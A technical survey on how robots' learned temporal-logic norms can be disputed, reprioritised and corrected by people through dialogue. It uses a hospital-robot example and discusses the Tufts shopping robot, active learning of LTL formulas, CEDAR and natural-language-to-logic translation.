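# Disputing, reweighing and repairing an agent's learned temporal-logic norms through dialogue

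## Learned temporal-logic norms and the ways to dispute them

A norm is a rule about what an agent must or must not do, such as staying off a wet floor or not talking to someone who is on the phone. Designers can write norms into a robot by hand, or the robot can infer them from how people behave. Norms inferred this way are called learned norms. Researchers often write norms as formulas of temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about how things unfold over time. A planning program can compute with such a formula and cite it afterwards. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, built an agent that answers "why" questions in English by naming the rules that a different course of action would have broken.

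A person given such an answer may not accept it. The rule behind it may be wrong, rank too high, or lack an exception that everyone in that situation takes for granted. Whether the person can correct the rule depends on how the agent stores it, how the agent learned it, and how the agent resolves conflicts between rules.

### Traces and formulas

A trace is a sequence of states that records which of a fixed set of simple statements, called atomic propositions, are true at each step of a behaviour. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a mobile robot whose trace begins {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}. A labelling function takes the physical state of the robot and its surroundings and returns the set of propositions that are true in that state. A norm can depend only on what this function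 returns.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). At a given step of a trace:

- X φ ("next") is true if φ holds at the following step.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ holds at this step or a later one.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ holds at this step and at every later one.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every step before that.

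X and U would be enough, since F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. Standard LTL is interpreted over infinite traces. Its variant LTLf is interpreted over finite ones, which suits recorded behaviour because recordings end. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) defines X φ to be false at the last step of a trace, whatever φ is, so "next, the robot enters" and "next, the robot does not enter" are both false there.

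A constructed example will serve throughout. A hospital robot has learned G(rest → ¬enter), "never enter a ward during rest hours". Here is a four-step trace, with the part inside the G evaluated at each step:

| Step | What is true | rest → ¬enter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | holds, because rest is false |
| 1 | enter | holds, because rest is false |
| 2 | rest | holds, because the robot stays out |
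| 3 | rest, enter | fails |

G requires all four steps to pass, so the trace violates the norm. The same trace satisfies F rest, because rest is true at step 2. It also satisfies ¬rest U enter, because the robot enters at step 1 and rest is false at step 0.

*Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (Alechina, 2016) argues that doubts about whether LTL can express norms rest on a bad translation that reads "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true". In the hospital rule, the G only specifies when the condition applies. The obligation comes from the planner, which tries to make every formula on its list true.

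### How an agent infers a norm, and why several fit

The program in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) searches for simple formulas that fit the demonstrations. A simple formula has few symbols. A formula fits if the demonstrations violate it much less than random behaviour in the same environment does. The program measures violation by the smallest number of steps that must be deleted from a trace to make the formula true, with later steps counting slightly less. In the hospital trace, deleting step 3 is enough, so with a discount factor of 0.99 per step the violation is 0.99³, or about 0.97. The comparison with random behaviour rules out empty formulas such as "always true", which no behaviour can violate.

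Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their method on a simulated vacuum robot that followed G((X vacuum) U roomClean), roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The three ten-step demonstrations were identical because the environment is deterministic. The search found G(roomClean) and G(F roomClean) in all twenty runs but never found the true formula. A better search would not have helped, because G(F roomClean) fits the demonstrations slightly better than the true formula and is shorter, with three symbols instead of five. Several formulas remained, and those that fit the demonstrations better were longer, so they leave the choice among them to the system's designer.

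The problem is worse when the learner has only good examples and no random behaviour to compare them with. The survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) calls this "an inherently ill-posed problem", because the smallest formula that fits is "true", which allows every trace. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, cap the formula's size and look for one that fits the examples, such that no other fitting formula within the cap allows strictly fewer traces.

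Suppose the hospital robot learned its rule by watching staff go in and out by day and stay out during rest hours, and no alarm ever sounded. G(rest → ¬enter) fits these demonstrations. So does G((rest ∧ ¬alarm) → ¬enter), which says to stay out during rest hours unless there is an alarm (∧ means "and"). Because alarm is false at every step, rest ∧ ¬alarm is true exactly when rest is, so the two formulas give the same verdict on every demonstration. More demonstrations without an alarm would not distinguish them. Both tie-breakers favour the rule without the exception, which is shorter (four symbols against six, counting a negated proposition as one) and allows fewer traces. Tightness would even favour a third formula over both, G((rest → ¬enter) ∧ ¬alarm), which adds that no alarm ever sounds, although nobody means that as a norm.

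The gap extends beyond this example. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) proves that for most fragments of LTL, no finite set of finite examples, even one with both good and bad examples, can single out a formula. For instance, F p ("p happens eventually") and "p happens within n steps" agree on every example in a finite set if n is larger than the length of the longest example.

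Assigning probabilities to norms does not settle the choice between the two hospital rules either. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) has each agent keep a probability for every candidate norm. The probability rises when others act against their own interest in a way the norm would explain, such as leaving the apples on someone else's land. But the two hospital rules predict the same behaviour on a quiet afternoon, so observing that behaviour leaves the odds between them where the agent's starting assumptions put them.

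The rules discussed so far at least fit the evidence, but learned norms can also be wrong. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed language models as newcomers in small simulated communities, each governed by one of 50 arbitrary hidden norms. The models had 200 steps to work out the norm from other agents' behaviour and from public sanctions, and they stated their beliefs in English, not in logic. In new episodes on the same floor plan, the best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without a violation 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 44.0% of the time, and 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept believing a false rule about staying away from members of other groups while those around it made 173 moves that contradicted the rule and drew no penalty. It revised this belief only after a sanction for a move of its own. The jump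 from 44.0% to 90.7% is a fairly strong argument for letting people state corrections outright instead of waiting for the agent to notice its mistake.

### Priority orders and weights

Two norms conflict when the agent ought to obey both and cannot. Suppose the hospital robot has a second norm, that every patient's water jug must arrive within the hour. If five jugs are due in one ward during rest hours, the robot can either break the first norm by going in once, or wait and deliver all five late.

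| Action | Entries during rest hours | Late jugs | Weighted sum (4 per entry, 1 per jug) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the robot adds up weights, it enters, because 4 is less than 5. If it follows a strict priority order with the rest norm on top, it compares entries first and considers jugs only to break a tie. Waiting involves no entries, so it waits, and it would do the same with fifty jugs. With three jugs, waiting has a total weight of only 3, so the robot waits under either method, and a person who has only seen it on slack days could not tell which one it uses.

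Large enough weights can sometimes imitate a strict order. In a ward of twenty patients, a weight of 21 on the rest norm would be enough, because at most twenty jugs can be late. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that in general no set of weights reproduces a strict order, except in special cases, such as when objectives are either met or missed. They also warn that good weights vary with the scenario and are easy to misread.

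*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a simulated vacuum robot with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200), let no human come to harm (40,000) and don't talk to people who are speaking (5). A human talking on the phone could walk into broken glass on the floor. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, for a penalty of 200. Warning the human carries a penalty of about 4 for the likely interruption, plus 100 for leaving the glass there forever (1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99). The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call.

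Nearly all of that sum comes from the norm with the lowest weight. Raising the discount factor to 0.996 brings the penalty for the abandoned glass to 250. The robot would then damage itself to clean up, even though no norm or weight has changed. Someone who objects to that choice might spend a long time adjusting the weights when the discount factor is responsible.

The two methods can also be combined. In the question-answering agent of Kasenberg and colleagues, every rule has both a priority and a weight. The agent trades off rules of the same priority by weighted sum, and never breaks a higher-priority rule to satisfy lower ones. Rulebooks are more general still. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) applies them to a car merging onto a highway. Avoiding a collision ranks above keeping a three-second gap, while the gap in front and the gap behind may rank equally.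 A rulebook may also leave two rules incomparable, with neither above the other and no rate of exchange between them. This may accurately describe many human norms, but several plans can then survive the comparison, so the agent needs another way to choose one.

### Four things to dispute

Suppose an alarm sounds in a ward during rest hours, but the robot stays in the corridor. When a nurse asks why, it cites the norm G(rest → ¬enter), which means that it must never enter during rest hours. The nurse could object in four ways, each aimed at a different part of the agent.

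| Dispute | What the nurse might say | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | "Rest hours ended at three. Your clock is slow." | The labelling function, or the sensor behind it |
| The content of the rule | "Going in is fine. It's noise we can't have." | The formula, perhaps to G(rest → ¬noise) |
| A missing exception | "Not when there's an alarm." | One condition in the formula: G((rest ∧ ¬alarm) → ¬enter) |
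| Its priority | "True, but answering an alarm matters more." | The priority order or the weights |

Correcting a fact changes no formulas, but it affects how every norm that mentions rest hours applies. People may also dispute what would have happened, as when the robot replies that the alternative was impossible. The error is then in the robot's model of what its actions do. If the slow clock was also used to label the demonstrations, the learned rule may also be wrong. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, guard against bad records by grouping each observed trace with slight variants of it and requiring the formula to fit at least one trace in each group. This helps when a sensor is faulty, but it can't make up for a situation missing from the demonstrations, such as an alarm.

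A dispute about content may involve a concept missing from the robot's vocabulary. If the labelling function has no proposition for noise, for example, no edit to the formula will capture what the nurse means until someone builds a noise detector. If the necessary propositions exist, the direct remedy is to delete one rule and state another. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that lets users do this in ordinary conversation.

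Adding an exception also edits the formula, but it is a much safer edit because it only weakens the rule. Every trace that satisfied the old rule satisfies the new one, and the only traces that gain approval are those in which every rest-hour entry came during an alarm. The noise rule, by contrast, changes verdicts in both directions, since quiet visits become acceptable and a clatter in the corridor becomes a violation. The nurse's verdict on a single example, in which the robot goes in during rest hours and during an alarm, would be enough to decide between the hospital rule with the exception and the one without.

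People will most easily confuse the exception with the change of priority, because the robot may act the same way under either. Its explanation would differ, however. A robot that answers the alarm breaks no rule if the exception is in place, but if only the priority has changed, it still breaks the rest norm, though for a good reason, and a plan that deals with the alarm from the corridor would still count as better. Both remedies also need a norm that sends the robot in, such as G(alarm → F enter), because the exception only lifts a prohibition, and lowering the rest norm's rank does nothing if no other norm competes with it.

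Changing a norm's priority can also have effects the nurse does not intend. Suppose answering an alarm weighs 3 and the rest norm weighs 4. If the nurse cuts the rest norm to 2, the robot will enter the ward when the alarm sounds, but it will also enter during rest hours when three water jugs are late. Previously, three late jugs would have left it in the corridor. If the norms are instead ranked in a strict order, moving the alarm norm above the rest norm does not affect the choice between rest and water, but it also puts the alarm norm above every norm that previously ranked between it and the rest norm.

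## Adding, removing and supposing away rules: the Tufts shopping robot

The simplest way for the nurse to correct the robot would be to tell it the right rule. In 2019, Kasenberg and colleagues at Tufts University built a system for this. Its user can ask a robot why it did something, add or delete a rule in English, and try out a change before making it. Their three-page paper is probably still the most direct attempt to let people dispute an agent's temporal-logic norms in conversation.

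### From a sentence to a formula

The robot stores its rules in violation enumeration language (VEL), which is LTL with objects added. Where LTL has a single proposition such as "bought", VEL has bought(o), which can be true of one object and false of another. A formula can start with ∀o ("for every object o"), ∃o ("for some object o") or ⟨o⟩. With ⟨o⟩, the robot counts a separate violation for each object for which the rest of the formula fails, so stealing two things is worse than stealing one.

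The robot can plan with much of this language but can discuss only a small part of it. A rule that the user adds, removes or asks about may use ∀ and ∃, but it may contain only one temporal operator, G or F, followed by a list of simple statements joined by "and". "Not" may stand before any statement or before the whole list, and each statement can mention at most one object.

This also covers the hospital rule G(rest → ¬enter), which means the same as G¬(rest ∧ enter), and the version with the alarm exception, G¬(rest ∧ ¬alarm ∧ enter). So the nurse could give this robot the exception, but not the duty to enter after an alarm, G(alarm → F enter). That rule doesn't fit because it has an F inside a G, and the planner could not use it anyway. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) restricts the planner to formulas whose violation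 always shows after finitely many steps and formulas whose satisfaction always does. The duty is neither kind. However long the robot has waited after an alarm, it might still enter, and even if it has entered after every alarm so far, another might follow.

The system reads a sentence such as "You must not leave the store" with a parser based on combinatory categorial grammar, in which each word has a type that determines what it can combine with. The parser turns the sentence into predicates, and a further step maps these onto a formula, here G¬leave. The opening words determine what happens to the formula. "You must" and "you should" add a requirement, while "you mustn't" and "you can't" add a prohibition. "You don't have to" removes a requirement, and "you may" removes a prohibition. The full list also includes an easily confused pair, since "you can't leave" forbids leaving, but "you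 can not leave", in the sense of being free to stay, removes a requirement to leave.

The system also translates formulas back into English for its answers, and this step loses information. Kasenberg and colleagues render ⟨o⟩ as "every", because expressing the counting would have made the sentences needlessly complex. The robot therefore states one of its rules as "I must leave the store while holding everything". A listener could easily conclude that leaving with one of two things is no better than leaving with neither, when it halves the violation.

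### The shopping trip

The demonstration takes place in a simulated shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot's owner wants both but has given it only enough money for one. The robot has two rules:

- S, against stealing: ⟨o⟩.G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
- E, for getting everything: ⟨o⟩.F(leave ∧ holding(o))

S has the higher priority, so no number of missing objects can justify a theft. The robot picks up the glasses, buys them and leaves. It could just as well have bought the watch, since either choice leaves one object behind.

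If the owner then asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses. If the owner asks why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible. A harder question is why it didn't leave the store while holding everything, because it could have done that by stealing.

To answer, the robot temporarily adds the opposite of what happened, "leave while holding everything", as its highest-priority rule and plans the trip again. The best plan is now to pick up both objects, pay for the watch and walk out with both. The rule against stealing still applies, ranked second, so the plan contains only one theft. The robot compares this plan with what it did and replies that the alternative "would have broken more important rules".

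In response to follow-up questions, the robot gives the steps of the alternative plan, the rules that plan would have broken, and the comparison behind its answer, which is that walking out with unpaid glasses is worse than going home without the watch. It can report that one rule outranks another but can't explain why, and the system doesn't accept any sentence for reordering existing rules.

The formula behind this question is easy to get wrong. Kasenberg and colleagues (2020) write the fact that the robot has to explain as ∀x.G¬(leftStore ∧ holding(x)), "for every object, the robot never left holding it". This is false because the robot left with the glasses, so the robot should have responded to this formula by rejecting the question. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) has ∃x instead, "there is some object that the robot never left holding", which is what the owner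 meant. An owner who talks to the robot in English sees neither formula and could only notice the mistake from an odd reply.

### Commands and suppositions

| What the owner says | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did you not …?" | Nothing lasting, though the robot remembers the alternative plan for follow-up questions | All rules and priorities |
| "You must not …" | The robot gains a rule, in first place, and updates its record of which rules it broke | The old rules and their order |
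| "You may …" | The robot loses a rule and updates the same record | The other rules |
| "Suppose you didn't have to …" | The robot makes a hypothetical set of rules and a plan to go with it | The real rules |
| "Make it so" | The supposed change of rules becomes real | What the robot did on the trip |

When the owner says "You must not leave the store" after the trip, the robot replies "Okay". If the owner then asks which rules it broke, it answers that it did not leave with the watch and that it left the store. It is judging a finished trip by a rule that did not exist at the time. The answer lets the owner check that the robot has understood the rule, but gives no information about the next trip. The robot doesn't mention that it can no longer satisfy E, which requires leaving the store. It also lists the new rule last, although the system ranks it first.

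"You may leave the store" deletes the prohibition and returns the robot to its original two rules. A permission in this system is only the absence of a prohibition, which makes exceptions awkward. If the nurse told the hospital robot, "You may enter when there is an alarm," the system would try to delete a rule against entering when there is an alarm. The robot has no such rule, and its actual rule against entering during rest hours would stay unchanged. To add the exception, the nurse would have to delete the whole rest rule and then dictate the longer version.

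Suppositions are more informative than direct commands because they let the owner hear the effect of a rule change before making it. In the demonstration, the owner says, "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything." The robot makes a new plan under the remaining rule and answers that it would have left the store and broken no rules. The owner then says "Make it so", and the robot deletes the rule. A careful owner would therefore do better to suppose a change before commanding it.

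The forecast can still mislead the owner, who hears one plan and may think the rules require it. With only the rule against stealing left, every plan that avoids stealing is equally good, including buying the watch or never leaving. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest breaking the tie with a small penalty for each step, ranked below everything else, which favours the shortest trip. That would explain why the robot says it would simply have left.

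### Where a new rule ranks

The system always puts the newest rule above all earlier ones. Whether this matters depends on the rule. Let N be the new rule G¬leave, "never leave the store". The numbers below are violations of each rule:

| Plan | N | S | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the store | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Leave with nothing | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Buy one object and leave with it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Buy one object and leave with both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

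With N at the top, the order is N, S, E. Only the first plan doesn't violate N, so the robot stays in the store forever.

With the order S, N, E, the rule against stealing eliminates the last plan. N then eliminates the other two that involve leaving, so the robot again stays in the store.

Ranking N lowest gives the order S, E, N. Once the last plan is ruled out, buying one object leaves the fewest objects behind, so the robot buys one and leaves, as it would have if the owner had said nothing.

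The top and the middle give the same result because N and S can't conflict: stealing involves leaving, so a robot that never leaves never steals. N could also share a priority level with E, in which case the robot trades them off by weight. If the penalty is 1 for each missing object and w for leaving, the total is 2 for staying and w + 1 for leaving with one object. The robot stays if w is more than 1 and leaves if it is less. The two plans tie at w = 1, the weight Arnold and colleagues give both original rules.

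Putting the newest rule first guarantees that a correction has some effect. If N were at the bottom of the order, it would have none, and the robot would say "Okay" and then do what its owner had just forbidden. But putting the newest rule first also lets a casual instruction override the rule against stealing. Suppose the owner forgets to hand over any money and says, "You must leave the store while holding the watch." The robot would steal the watch if this rule came first, but would go without it if the rule were in the middle or at the bottom. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that some moral norms could be irremovable, but that alone would not help here, because the new rule outranks the rule against stealing without removing it.

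Deleting a rule and later restoring it has a similar effect. If the owner deletes and restores E, it comes back above S, and on the next trip the robot buys one object and steals the other. The robot came up with this same plan to answer the "why" question, where it gave the theft as a reason against the plan.

Rewording a rule also moves it to the top of the ranking, which can cause problems when the user is adding an exception. When the nurse replaces the rest rule with a version that allows for alarms, the new rule forbids less but outranks every other rule. If a rule about delivering urgent medicine within ten minutes used to rank above the rest rule, the robot will now keep the medicine in the corridor during rest hours unless an alarm is sounding, even though the nurse only wanted to relax the rest rule.

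Kasenberg and colleagues propose an alternative for future work, in which the robot would work out what it would do with the new rule at different priorities, show the user the results, and ask which is best. With N, the owner would choose between the robot staying in the store forever and shopping as before. Seeing these options would probably make the owner withdraw the command or say what they really meant.

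The proposal works less well for the watch rule if the robot has money for one object. The robot then buys the watch and leaves, whichever of the three positions the rule is in. The owner would see the same plan three times and have no basis for choosing, yet the choice would decide whether the robot steals on a day when it has no money. A useful preview would need to include a situation in which the positions lead to different behaviour. Someone can easily think of one for a shop with two objects, but in a hospital with dozens of norms, the robot would need a way to search for such situations.

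### Fixed wording and free wording

To remove a rule, the user has to specify it exactly. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that later versions could accept approximate matches or ask which rule the user means. Questions and commands also have to follow set forms, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the system would not cope well with people who don't know the forms. The robot never starts a conversation and keeps no model of what its user already knows, so a user who doesn't ask about a conflict between two rules will not hear of it. The system also doesn't check who is speaking, so a stranger could delete the rule against stealing as easily as the owner could.

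Language models have since made free wording possible, but they also introduce errors. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets people write rules in their own words for plans such as a family holiday or a wedding. A language model translates each strict rule into LTL, and the system then translates the LTL back into English for the user to check. A user who finds a mistake deletes the rule and enters it again.

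Lee and colleagues tested the translator on 36 rules written by participants in their user study. On average, its formulas were 83% similar to the researchers' own, measured by the number of characters that differed. This is a weak measure of correctness because changing a few characters can greatly change a formula's meaning. For a rule that the cook must get a snack during the cooking, the model should have produced F(cooking_active ∧ snack_given), but it produced F(snack_given), which is satisfied even if the snack comes after the cooking is over.

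Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, used a stricter test, which counts a translation as correct only if exactly the same traces satisfy it and the intended formula. The best of their five models, Claude Opus 4.7, got 69% right with a few examples in the prompt. On instructions for a simulated vehicle moving among coloured regions, it got 48% right. Accuracy fell as formulas became more complex. They generated the formulas at random, some with as many as 80 symbols, so the results are a poor guide to short norms like "never leave the store". But the results suggest that going beyond the 2019 fragment to rules with nested operators, like G(alarm → F enter), makes mistranslation more likely.

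U-Define also handles importance differently, by having users mark each rule as hard, meaning the plan must never break it, or soft, meaning it is a preference. An earlier version had a strictness slider, but people found it difficult to pick a number or tell what it did. According to Lee and colleagues, the two labels made users more satisfied with the system and improved their view of its usefulness. The labels only partly avoid the question of where a new rule ranks. The system sorts candidate plans by how many hard rules they break, so a plan that breaks one grave hard rule ranks above a plan that breaks two trivial ones.

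### What the Tufts group tested, and where the rules came from

The 2019 dialogue paper demonstrates the system on the shopping example and reports no test with users. For their companion paper on explanations, Kasenberg and colleagues ran a study with 89 participants recruited online. Each participant read five short transcripts and rated, on a five-point scale, whether they understood the robot, understood how it made decisions, and trusted it to obey norms. Some participants saw the system's real answers, while others saw vague ones ("The alternative would have broken more important rules") or answers with the formulas translated word for word.

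The real answers did better than both alternatives on the two questions about understanding, but on trust they clearly beat only the word-for-word formulas. The participants did not talk to the robot, or add, delete or dispute any rules. Kasenberg and colleagues later warned against reading the study as support for their method of finding explanations, because the versions differed mainly in how they put the answers into English. Whether people can use these commands to get the behaviour they want is therefore an open question, and the problems with ranking give some reason for doubt.

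The system is also far from being a working robot. It assumes that actions always have the same effects and that the robot knows all of them. Planning time grows exponentially with the number of rules. Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz call the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains" in their slides for *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*.

The researchers wrote both of the shopping robot's original rules and set their priorities, so the robot did not learn either rule. The slides list a long-term goal to learn objectives from language and behaviour and correct them if needed, but for learning they refer to the separate 2017 work with the vacuum robot. The two systems could not be connected without changes. One of the two formulas that the vacuum robot's learner found in every run, G(F roomClean), is of a type that the later planner rules out, and the user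 could not discuss it because it has one operator inside another.

The group's later papers develop the robot's explanations much further than its handling of disputes. Arnold and colleagues describe adding and removing rules as ways to "directly correct the robot's behavior", but the commands are the same as in 2019. Kasenberg and colleagues had called the 2019 system a step toward two-way model reconciliation, in which the robot and the person each come to understand the other's models and values better. In that system, the person can ask about the robot's rules, but the robot learns about the person's only from explicit commands, and it cannot tell whether a correction is well considered or a slip of the tongue.

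## Correcting a rule by judging examples or its restatement

The nurse who wants to correct the hospital robot may not be able to phrase the rule precisely enough for a parser, and a language model may mistranslate looser wording. But the nurse can tell whether a particular visit to the ward was acceptable, and whether an English sentence matches the rule they have in mind. In some methods, a program shows the person examples of behaviour and infers the formula from their verdicts. In others, a program writes a formula, translates it back into English, and revises the formula until the person accepts the translation.

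### Finding examples on which two rules disagree

The learning program by Roy and Huang asks its user to label traces as acceptable or unacceptable. It is an active learner, which means that it chooses the traces itself. Some earlier active learners for temporal logic also required the user to check whole formulas and come up with traces that exposed their errors, which is hard for anyone without training in logic. The new program works as follows:

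1. The user labels a few starting traces.
2. The program lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with every label so far. This list is the version space, and a shortest formula on it becomes the hypothesis.
3. The program takes another formula from the list, called a rival, and looks for a trace that one of the two accepts and the other rejects.
4. If no such trace exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.
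5. If there is such a trace, the user labels it. The label contradicts either the hypothesis or the rival, and the program deletes the loser along with every other formula that disagrees with the label. If the hypothesis lost, the rival takes its place.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until every remaining rival means the same as the hypothesis. It then allows longer formulas and continues, up to a maximum size.

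To find a distinguishing trace, the program first tries all short traces. If none works, it builds traces one step at a time, tracking what the remaining steps must satisfy for each formula to hold. For example, if neither a nor b is true in the first step, a U b ("a until b") has already failed, but F b ("eventually b") can still be satisfied by a later b. Adding a step where b is true gives a trace that satisfies F b but not a U b.

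A single step in which the robot enters during rest hours while an alarm is sounding is enough to distinguish the hospital rule with the alarm exception from the rule without it. If the nurse accepts this trace, the program deletes "never enter during rest hours" and also the third candidate, which added that no alarm ever sounds.

Roy and Huang illustrate the method with a service robot that picks up and delivers objects. The user has in mind the rule G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), which means that after every pickup, a delivery follows at a later step, with no other pickup in between. The user accepts a trace in which the robot picks something up and then delivers it, and rejects one in which both happen in the same step. The program then asks if anything necessary is missing, and the user replies that every pickup calls for a delivery. This reply becomes the hint G(pickup → F deliver),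 and the program starts with the formulas consistent with it.

At one point the hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver), "after every pickup, there is a delivery at some later step", and the rival is the true rule. The program shows the user a trace with a pickup, a second pickup and then a delivery. The hypothesis accepts this trace because a delivery follows both pickups, but the true rule rejects it because the robot picks up a second object before delivering the first. The user also rejects it, so the true rule becomes the hypothesis. The program stops after 16 labels, including the first two. Without the hint it needs 20.

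### What the guarantee assumes

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas in 5,540 runs. For 20 of the targets, it could request labels for any trace ("free traces"). The other 16 belonged to four small simulated environments, such as an office and a taxi service, where it could only request labels for traces the environment can produce. Each run started with ten labelled traces. When the program compared the hypothesis with every rival and had no misleading hints, it identified every target. On average it needed 6.2 further labels over free traces and 2.5 in the environments, even though some runs had up to 5.1 million candidate formulas.

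No people took part. The teacher was a program that evaluated the target formula on each trace, so its labels were always right. The proof that the method works also assumes that the labels are right, that some formula within the size limit expresses the intended rule, that the method compares all rival formulas, and that its search finds a distinguishing trace whenever one exists.

Ten Cate and colleagues proved that finite sets of examples cannot single out a formula in most fragments of LTL, so some limit on the formulas is unavoidable. For part of the logic, they also showed that this problem can be avoided by letting a person judge a pattern that stands for infinitely many traces. Someone who accepts "any number of empty steps, then p" rules out every rule of the form "p happens within n steps" at once.

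In the experiments, the size limit was always one more than the size of the target, so it revealed the length of the answer almost exactly. A real user would have to guess the limit. Too high a guess can slow the program considerably. For targets of size 7, raising the limit from 8 to 9 increased the running time from about 8 seconds to 70. If the guess is too low, the search excludes the right rule. Suppose the nurse thinks that an alarm should lift the ban on entering for the rest of the day. Written in the most straightforward way, this rule has ten symbols, so a program with a limit of 8 would miss it and return a shorter rule that happened to fit the nurse's labels.

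Two different rules can also be equivalent in a given environment. In the taxi simulation, "the passenger eventually arrives" and "the taxi picks up the passenger, who eventually arrives" count as the same rule, because no passenger can arrive without a pickup. Likewise, the two rest-hour rules are equivalent if the simulated hospital never produces an alarm. The program would then start with the shorter rule and drop the exception without asking the nurse about it.

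Shortcuts make this worse. In runs where the program compared the hypothesis with only three rivals per round, it identified between 40 and 64 of 80 targets in the environments, depending on which rivals it tried first. Roy and Huang checked the results on random traces, but in the environments, 60 traces per run exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas. The wrong formulas that longer testing also missed disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random traces. That error is small by most standards, but an alarm during rest hours, the case the nurse cares about, may be just as rare.

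### Hints that help and hints that mislead

The program can prompt for hints at two levels. The first is the kind of error, such as an event that should not happen, a missing event, or events in the wrong order. The second is which events are involved, and this answer becomes a formula that every acceptable trace must satisfy. The program can use a hint to decide which rival formulas to try first, or to restrict the search to formulas that match it.

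Correct hints of the first kind, used to restrict the search, reduced the number of labels by 10% over free traces and 16% in the environments. These hints also came from the simulated teacher, and Roy and Huang left translating a person's answer into a formula to future work. Incorrect hints did no harm when they only affected the order of the rivals. When incorrect hints restricted the search, the program identified only 58 to 74 of 100 targets over free traces and 43 of 80 in the environments.

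A user could easily give such a hint without making what most people would call a mistake. If asked what should not happen, the nurse might say, "The robot shouldn't enter during rest hours." As a hint, this means that every acceptable trace satisfies G(rest → ¬enter), which is false if the intended rule has an alarm exception. The program would then consider only formulas that reject every entry during rest hours. Since all of these reject entry even during an alarm, it would have no reason to ask about that case. The exception would be lost unless one of the starting traces happened to show an acceptable entry during an alarm. People often leave out exceptions when they state rules, so using hints only for ordering seems much safer, even though it saved almost no labels.

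### One expert's counterexamples in CEDAR

In *CEDAR*, Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi (2026) describe an agent that plays Minecraft under instructions such as "sleep at night". The agent stores each rule as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads a trace step by step, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts the trace if the machine finishes in a state marked as accepting. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, which is usually harder to read.

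A language model answers most of the questions about which traces an instruction allows. A person can then correct the result with counterexamples, by annotating a recording, demonstrating the right behaviour or writing out a trace. This takes more effort than labelling, because the person has to notice what is wrong with the current rule. The rule about sleeping at night needed eight human counterexamples, a rule about mining only at night needed five, and a rule about staying in one forest needed four. One expert, an author of the paper, provided all of them, so the counts are weak evidence of how a newcomer would do.

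Once the agent has a rule, it combines the rule's automaton with its task's automaton, and the result allows only traces that both accept. In five trials with the sleeping rule, the agent found a diamond and obeyed the rule every time. None of the four versions of agents that write their own code did both in the same trial. Five trials are few, and they test whether the agent follows the rule it learned, not whether that rule is the one the person meant.

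The learning algorithm allows for errors by the language model. To decide whether two histories leave the agent in the same situation, it compares the model's answers over many possible continuations. If the model gets a share η of its answers wrong at random, its answers for two equivalent histories will differ about 2η(1−η) of the time, which is 18% for an error rate of 10%. The algorithm therefore treats the histories as different only if the answers differ clearly more often than that. It does not allow for errors in the person's counterexamples, which override the model's answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong counterexample can lead the agent to learn the wrong rule.

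### Putting the formula back into words

Some people would rather read a sentence than judge a series of traces. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) presents a translator for them that turns requests into formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as speed. STL operators can carry time limits, so F[0,300] means "at some point in the next 300 seconds". After translating the user's request, the system puts the formula back into English. The user either accepts this restatement or explains what is wrong, in which case the translator tries again, for up to ten rounds. The component that writes the restatement receives only the formula. If it also received the request, it might describe what the user wanted instead of what the formula means.

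In one example, the user asks that a projector's blackout blind stay closed for the next five minutes. The first formula is F[0,300] blind_closed, and the restatement reads, "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds." The user objects that it must stay closed throughout. The translator changes F to G, and the user accepts.

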